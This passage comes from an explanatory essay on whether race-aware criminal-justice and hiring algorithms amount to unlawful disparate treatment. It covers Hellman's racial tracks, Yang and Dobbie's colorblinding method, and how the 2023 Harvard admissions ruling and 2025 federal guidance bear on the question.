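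In the worked example, a white defendant who will not reoffend has a 25% chance of a false positive on the white track and a 40% chance on the Black track. For a Black defendant who will not reoffend, the figures are reversed. Before anyone looks at their files, each has a reason to prefer the track for his own race.

In Purves and Davis's drug-conviction case, by contrast, the white track adds more points for each conviction and is otherwise identical to the Black track, so no white defendant can do better on it. Any white defendant who did not yet know what was in his record would choose the Black track, just as he would choose the Black cut-off. Correcting for biased drug arrests, one of Hellman's main reasons for using tracks, could easily produce a tool like this. Purves and Davis are right that tracks *can* benefit both groups, which is all they claim, but designers would have to check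 that a particular pair of tracks does so.

They do not conclude that using different thresholds by race is wrong. Raising the cut-off for Black defendants leaves white defendants no worse off. Low-risk labels, unlike jobs or university places, are not in limited supply, so giving one to a Black defendant does not take one from anyone else.

Purves and Davis also think that benefits to both groups could help tracks survive strict scrutiny, whereas Hellman tries to avoid strict scrutiny altogether. They cite a 2020 study by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who found that giving algorithms access to race reduced the imbalance in errors while preserving predictive value. But Purves and Davis are unsure whether that study used a track tailored to white defendants.

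### Hellman's later work on discrimination

Hellman returned to disparate treatment in *Defining Disparate Treatment* (2023), which sets out four puzzles about the concept. She separates the question of what counts as a protected trait from that of what it means to act "because of" one. The Supreme Court addressed the second question in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), when it held that a federal ban on sex discrimination in employment covers discrimination against gay and transgender people. Hellman thinks the decision left many ambiguities.

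According to *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law*, the central question in the Court's recent cases is whether the person would have fared differently but for the protected trait. On this test, racial tracks look like disparate treatment. In the worked example, 48% of defendants of each race are labeled differently from a defendant of the other race with the same housing and schooling. But *Bostock* interpreted a statute, while Hellman's argument about tracks concerns the Constitution.

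Hellman's (2025) draft *Why the Proxy Problem Is So Hard* examines when a neutral trait, such as a postcode, stands in for a protected one. Under her own causal test, people discriminate on the basis of a trait when perceiving it causes them to treat someone differently than they otherwise would. For example, an employer discriminates if he consciously rejects race as a factor but unconsciously sees a Black applicant as less qualified. Discrimination in this sense can be justified, but Hellman writes that treating people differently on the basis of a protected trait is disparate treatment and carries a heavy burden of justification.

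Hellman does not apply the causal test to racial tracks, but it would seem to count them as disparate treatment. The white defendant with two drug convictions gets a high-risk label because the tool has recorded that he is white. The intermediate steps do not matter, because the draft also counts indirect causes, such as when race affects income and income affects whether a bank grants a loan. The test also seems to cover suspect descriptions, since the police in Oneonta stopped men because they saw that the men were Black. It may still exclude the census, because a person's answer does not cause officials to treat that person differently.

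Hellman could say that the draft offers a general definition of discrimination and that the constitutional definition is narrower. But she would then have to explain why some differences in treatment that race directly or indirectly causes fall outside the constitutional definition.

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* questions causal tests of this kind because people often perceive race and other relevant features together, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. This worry is reasonable for an employer's impression of a job applicant, but it is less of a problem for racial tracks because the tool records race separately from housing. Designers can change the entry for race, keep everything else the same, and see whether the label changes.

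Hellman's 2024 article *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* finds two separate commitments in equal protection doctrine: a ban on race-based differential treatment and a ban on officials intending to harm. A designer who uses tracks to make a tool fairer respects the ban on intending harm but may still violate the ban on differential treatment.

Hellman's explanation in the 2025 draft of why the law protects some traits gives racial tracks more support. She thinks treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than sorting them by the first letter of their surname. She uses this idea to decide when a neutral trait should count as a protected one. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, expresses much the same thing as rejecting women, so she would treat it as sex discrimination. She would not treat a preference for first-generation students as race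 discrimination, even if a university adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students.

Some tracks seem harmless by this standard. Giving less weight to Black defendants' drug arrests, to correct for biased policing, does not appear to demean anyone, but counting early school-leaving only against Black defendants might demean them.

Huq adds that many of these tools are trade secrets, and that a use of race the public cannot see may communicate nothing. But this argument would make secrecy a legal advantage, and a defendant who learned how the tool had scored him could still find its use of race demeaning.

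Hellman's account of demeaning treatment could therefore help a state justify some racial tracks. It does not show that these tracks avoid disparate treatment, because they use race itself and the draft requires justification even for harmless uses of race.

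## Other legal defences of race-aware algorithms, and the law since 2023

Racial tracks are one way to use race in building a tool. Designers can also consider race when they decide what to build, or use racial data to train a tool that never receives the race of the people it scores. Scholars have defended each of these practices, mostly on grounds other than Hellman's. The legal risk grows as race plays a more direct part in the prediction.

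### Changing a tool because of its racial effects

Suppose a city finds that its hiring algorithm rejects most Black applicants and wants to replace it with one that rejects fewer. Neither version uses race, but the city is making the change because of race. The main precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, then discarded the results because almost everyone who would have been promoted was white and the city feared a disparate impact suit from minority firefighters. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment. The city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have broken disparate impact law, and it did not have one.

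Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, and separately Joshua Kroll and colleagues, read *Ricci* as a bar to changing a model because of its racial impact. Kim (2022) rejects this reading in *Race-Aware Algorithms*. She thinks the Court was protecting particular firefighters who had spent time and money preparing for an exam that New Haven had promised to use. Hellman also reads the case as protecting identifiable people, and considers it irrelevant to racial tracks. On this view, future applicants have no claim to the old version of an algorithm that scores existing records, because nobody studies for one. The Court also seemed to approve of the city's attention to race in designing the exam, such as putting minority assessors on every oral panel.

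Kim and Hellman have the better reading for changes that designers make before a tool scores anyone. The answer is less clear if an employer ranks its applicants, dislikes the racial result and switches tools, because the applicants at the top of the old ranking are identifiable, even if they did nothing to prepare for it.

Kim argues more broadly that many race-aware methods are not disparate treatment. For example, an employer might drop supervisors' ratings from its data after finding that they undervalue Black employees. White applicants might do worse without the ratings, but they were never entitled to the advantage the ratings gave them. Designers can also change what a tool predicts. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues did this with a healthcare tool of the kind Eidelson mentions. Predicting chronic conditions instead of costs greatly reduced the racial disparity, and the tool remained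 about as predictive.

For constitutional cases, Kim adopts a distinction from the law professor Samuel Bagenstos. Governments may act with racial facts in mind, but they need a compelling reason to classify individuals by race. Justice Kennedy made a similar distinction in *Parents Involved* (2007), a case about assigning pupils to schools by race. He thought school boards could consider the racial makeup of neighbourhoods when choosing where to build schools.

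### Using race only in training

Some companies that sell hiring software advertise that they use racial data to develop their tools but not to score applicants. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, worked out two ways of doing this. They surveyed commonly used criminal justice tools and found that all exclude race. But in data from New York City, every input they tested was correlated with race, so those inputs could still serve partly as proxies for race in a tool that excludes it.

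They illustrate the problem with 50 white and 50 Black defendants, some of whom will miss a court date. In the example, 30% of the white defendants and 80% of the Black defendants have a criminal record. A model that includes race estimates the risk as:

risk = 3.8% + 54.1 points for a criminal record + 33.0 points for being Black

If the designers leave race out, the estimate becomes:

risk = 11.1% + 70.7 points for a criminal record

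Adding 33 points for being Black is a direct effect of race. Leaving race out removes the direct effect but creates a proxy effect. The weight on a criminal record rises by 16.6 points because having a record now partly indicates that a defendant is Black.

Yang and Dobbie's "colorblinding" method estimates the model with race and then assigns everyone the population average for race. Half of the defendants are Black, so everyone gets 16.5 points and a record adds only 54.1. Their alternative estimates the model from white defendants alone and applies it to everyone, on the theory that biased policing distorts white defendants' records less.

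They then tested the methods on 264,379 New York cases from 2008 to 2013, all involving Black or white men who had been free before trial. The last two columns show what would happen if the city released the half of these defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

| | Example: average risk, white | Example: average risk, Black | New York: Black share of those released | New York: released defendants who miss court |
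|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 20% | 80% | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race left out | 32% | 67% | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Colorblinding | 37% | 64% | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| White defendants' model for all | 20% | 53% | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Yang and Dobbie estimate that colorblinding would release about 3,500 more Black defendants citywide than leaving race out, and lead to 76 more missed appearances. The benefit shrinks as the city releases more people. At a 70% release rate, the model based on white defendants releases a slightly smaller share of Black defendants than a tool that leaves race out.

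The legal case for these methods is strong. Two defendants who differ only in race always get the same score, and therefore the same label. Yang and Dobbie argue that this is the equal treatment anticlassification requires. However, colorblinding achieves this by misstating each group's risk. In their example, 80% of Black defendants miss court, but the method predicts 64%. That is an improvement only if there is a good reason to disregard the difference.

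These methods also cannot replace racial tracks. In the earlier example with housing and schooling, neither trait was correlated with race and both groups reoffended equally often, so there would be no proxy effect to remove. Either method would therefore flag the same people as the race-blind tool.

Yang and Dobbie's figures provide some of the evidence Hellman lacked. Among white defendants, facing a property charge raised the estimated chance of missing court by 2.6 percentage points. In the model for all defendants, three quarters of whom were Black, it lowered the chance by 1.3 points, so the same trait evidently predicts differently by race in real data. But adding race to the model as a simple input barely improved accuracy, and Yang and Dobbie did not report how much using separate tracks by race would improve it.

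Other training-only methods, which try to equalise results between groups, have a more serious problem. In 2018 Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley showed that hiding a trait from an algorithm when it makes predictions can still produce unequal treatment, because the algorithm can reconstruct the trait from others. In their example, an employer hires on work experience, and the men have more of it. An algorithm trained to hire equal shares of men and women, without access to anyone's sex when it makes decisions, starts to favour applicants with long hair. This helps long-haired men and harms short-haired women, even though the method is meant to help women.

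Kim agrees that keeping race out of the prediction does not guarantee that a method is lawful, because a racist designer could use racial data in training to find good substitutes for race. She thinks designers are safer if they can give a reason for dropping each trait, such as unreliable data, than if they keep adjusting a model until it produces the racial proportions they want.

### Using race at the moment of prediction

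Kim is unsure whether the law allows a tool to use race when it scores someone. She expects courts to reject separate cut-offs that secure fixed racial proportions. But she would allow Hellman's main example, a tool that gives unstable housing different weights by race. Such a tool is not designed to meet a quota, does not consistently favour one group, and does not base the result on race alone.

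*Parents Involved* is a problem for this argument because it shows that a racial classification can trigger strict scrutiny without consistently favouring one race. Seattle used race as a tiebreaker for places at popular schools, favouring white or nonwhite pupils depending on which group was underrepresented at the school. The Supreme Court still applied strict scrutiny and struck the plan down.

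Kim also rejects the obvious test of causation, which is to change a person's recorded race and see whether the result changes. She would ask what would have happened if the designers had never taken race into account. Often nobody can say, because the designers could have built many different models. Emily Black and Matt Fredrikson found that removing one person from the training data can change the result for someone else. Kim's argument is a good reply to an applicant who complains about how designers chose their data. It is much weaker against a defendant who complains about racial tracks, because the complaint is about the tool the court used, and anyone can run that tool again with a different race.

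Other scholars assume that strict scrutiny or its statutory counterpart will apply, and try to show that race-aware algorithms can satisfy it. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, looks mainly to the Title VII cases on voluntary affirmative action. These allow an employer to correct a clear racial imbalance in a traditionally segregated job if doing so does not unnecessarily burden other workers.

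Bent also identifies a statutory obstacle. He imagines a city whose written exam predicts success well for white firefighters but not for nonwhite ones, while the reverse is true of its field test. The city wants to weight the written exam at 75% for white candidates and 25% for the others. This would formally set different scoring rules by race, which a 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids. The amendment covers "employment related tests", but it is unclear whether these include an algorithm that draws on existing records. Courts have been more lenient about rules that differ by sex. In 2016 a federal appeals court accepted that a fitness test could require 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women if the two standards were equally demanding.

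In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) defended race-aware algorithms using the cases on government contracts. They thought the university cases of the time were useless for algorithms, which have to quantify whatever they use. In 2003 the Supreme Court had rejected a Michigan admissions system that gave minority applicants 20 points out of 150, while approving a law school's unquantified, individual review. In the contracting cases, a government could give minority firms a numerical advantage if it had strong evidence of discrimination for which it shared responsibility, and if the size of the advantage matched the harm.

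This would suit some of Hellman's cases better than others. A state with evidence that its own police made biased drug arrests could give those arrests correspondingly less weight for Black defendants. A social network whose model misjudges Native American names has no such history. Ho and Xiang concede that much bias would go uncorrected. Kim adds that governments will be reluctant to collect evidence that exposes them to lawsuits.

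Both articles treat race-aware design as affirmative action, but "algorithmic affirmative action" does not fit racial tracks as Hellman describes them, because the tracks use race to improve predictions, not to give either group a preference. Kim finds some support for this distinction in a footnote in *Bakke*, the 1978 case on medical school admissions. Justice Powell wrote that if a school considered race only to correct inaccurate predictions of academic performance, arguably "there is no 'preference' at all".

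### Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard

In June 2023 the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The universities had defended the practice by citing the educational benefits of diversity. The Court held that these benefits were too hard to measure and that the racial categories were a poor means of achieving them. It also objected that the programs relied on stereotypes and counted race against some applicants. The decision also covers private institutions that receive federal money, because the Court applied the same standard to Title VI of the Civil Rights Act.

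The decision did not involve an algorithm, and the universities did not deny that they were classifying applicants by race, so it left open Hellman's question of whether racial tracks are disparate treatment. Kim reported in 2022 that no case law yet addressed whether race-aware model-building is legal. *Loomis*, the closest case in this debate, concerned sex and due process.

The Court's reasoning still makes racial tracks harder to defend. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that race may never count against an applicant. Harvard had argued that it only gave some applicants a plus, but he answered that a plus for one applicant is a minus for another when places are limited. In *The Zero-Sum Argument*, a 2023 essay, Hellman points out that this argument applies only where people compete for something scarce, which low-risk labels are not. But tracks can also count race against people directly, as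 when the tool in the worked example flags only Black defendants for leaving school early.

Strict scrutiny is also harder to survive now. Outside higher education, the Court recognised only two interests that had justified race-based government action, and more accurate prediction was not one of them. The two were remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot.

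Ho and Xiang's argument fits the interest in remedying past discrimination, but a state relying on it would need to identify an actual violation. Since the Constitution forbids only intentional discrimination, statistics showing that police arrest more Black people would not be enough to prove one. Lower courts have also become less receptive to contracting preferences. In July 2023 a federal court in Tennessee relied on the Harvard decision to stop a federal contracting program from presuming that members of certain racial groups were socially disadvantaged.

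Bent's Title VII cases remain in force because the Court did not interpret that statute. But Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that Title VI forbids intentional racial discrimination outright, and Title VII uses very similar words. Yang and Dobbie's methods are the least open to legal challenge, since they never score two people differently because of race.

### Neutral traits chosen for their racial effects

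The Court did not directly decide whether a university may choose a race-neutral policy, such as admitting the top tenth of every high school class, in order to enrol more Black students. The same question arises for a designer who picks a tool's inputs with race in mind. A university plainly may not reject applicants from certain postcodes in order to exclude Black students, so the top-tenth policy might seem unlawful too.

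*Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* distinguishes the postcode rule, which aims to harm people, from the top-tenth policy, which does not. Hellman argues that the ban on treating people differently by race and the ban on intending harm have different foundations, so courts cannot combine them into a ban on intending to benefit a racial group. She thinks courts should judge objectively what counts as harm, so a university's sincere belief that exclusion was good would be no defence.

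One difficulty is that places are limited, so admitting more Black students means admitting fewer others. Hellman could answer that the university accepts this effect without seeking it, since the Court has distinguished acting "because of" a harm from acting "in spite of" it. Her position also has some judicial support. Justice Gorsuch observed that Harvard could nearly reproduce its racial mix by helping poorer applicants and ending preferences for the children of donors, alumni and staff. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a new admissions policy at a selective Virginia high school, although opponents of the policy said the school board wanted racial balance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

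The Trump administration takes the opposite view. On 29 July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi issued guidance to organisations that receive federal funds. In the passage that Hellman quotes, Bondi wrote that neutral criteria that act as proxies for protected traits are unlawful "if designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on those traits. Her examples included "lived experience" and geographic targeting.

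Courts do not have to accept this interpretation, but an organisation that depends on federal money may not want to test it. A hospital could be at risk if its reason for no longer predicting costs was to help Black patients. It would be safer if it could show that it made the change because costs are a poor measure of illness.

The guidance makes intention decisive, but people also use "proxy" without implying any intention. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers using AI to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. Suppose an employer's algorithm starts to rely on zip codes without anyone intending it, as in a similar case about a bank that Hellman discusses in her 2025 draft. If a proxy requires intention, the zip code is not a proxy for race. On a purely statistical account, it is also not a proxy if it would still predict the outcome among people of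 the same race. But it probably is a proxy if what matters is that past discrimination explains why zip codes correlate with race.
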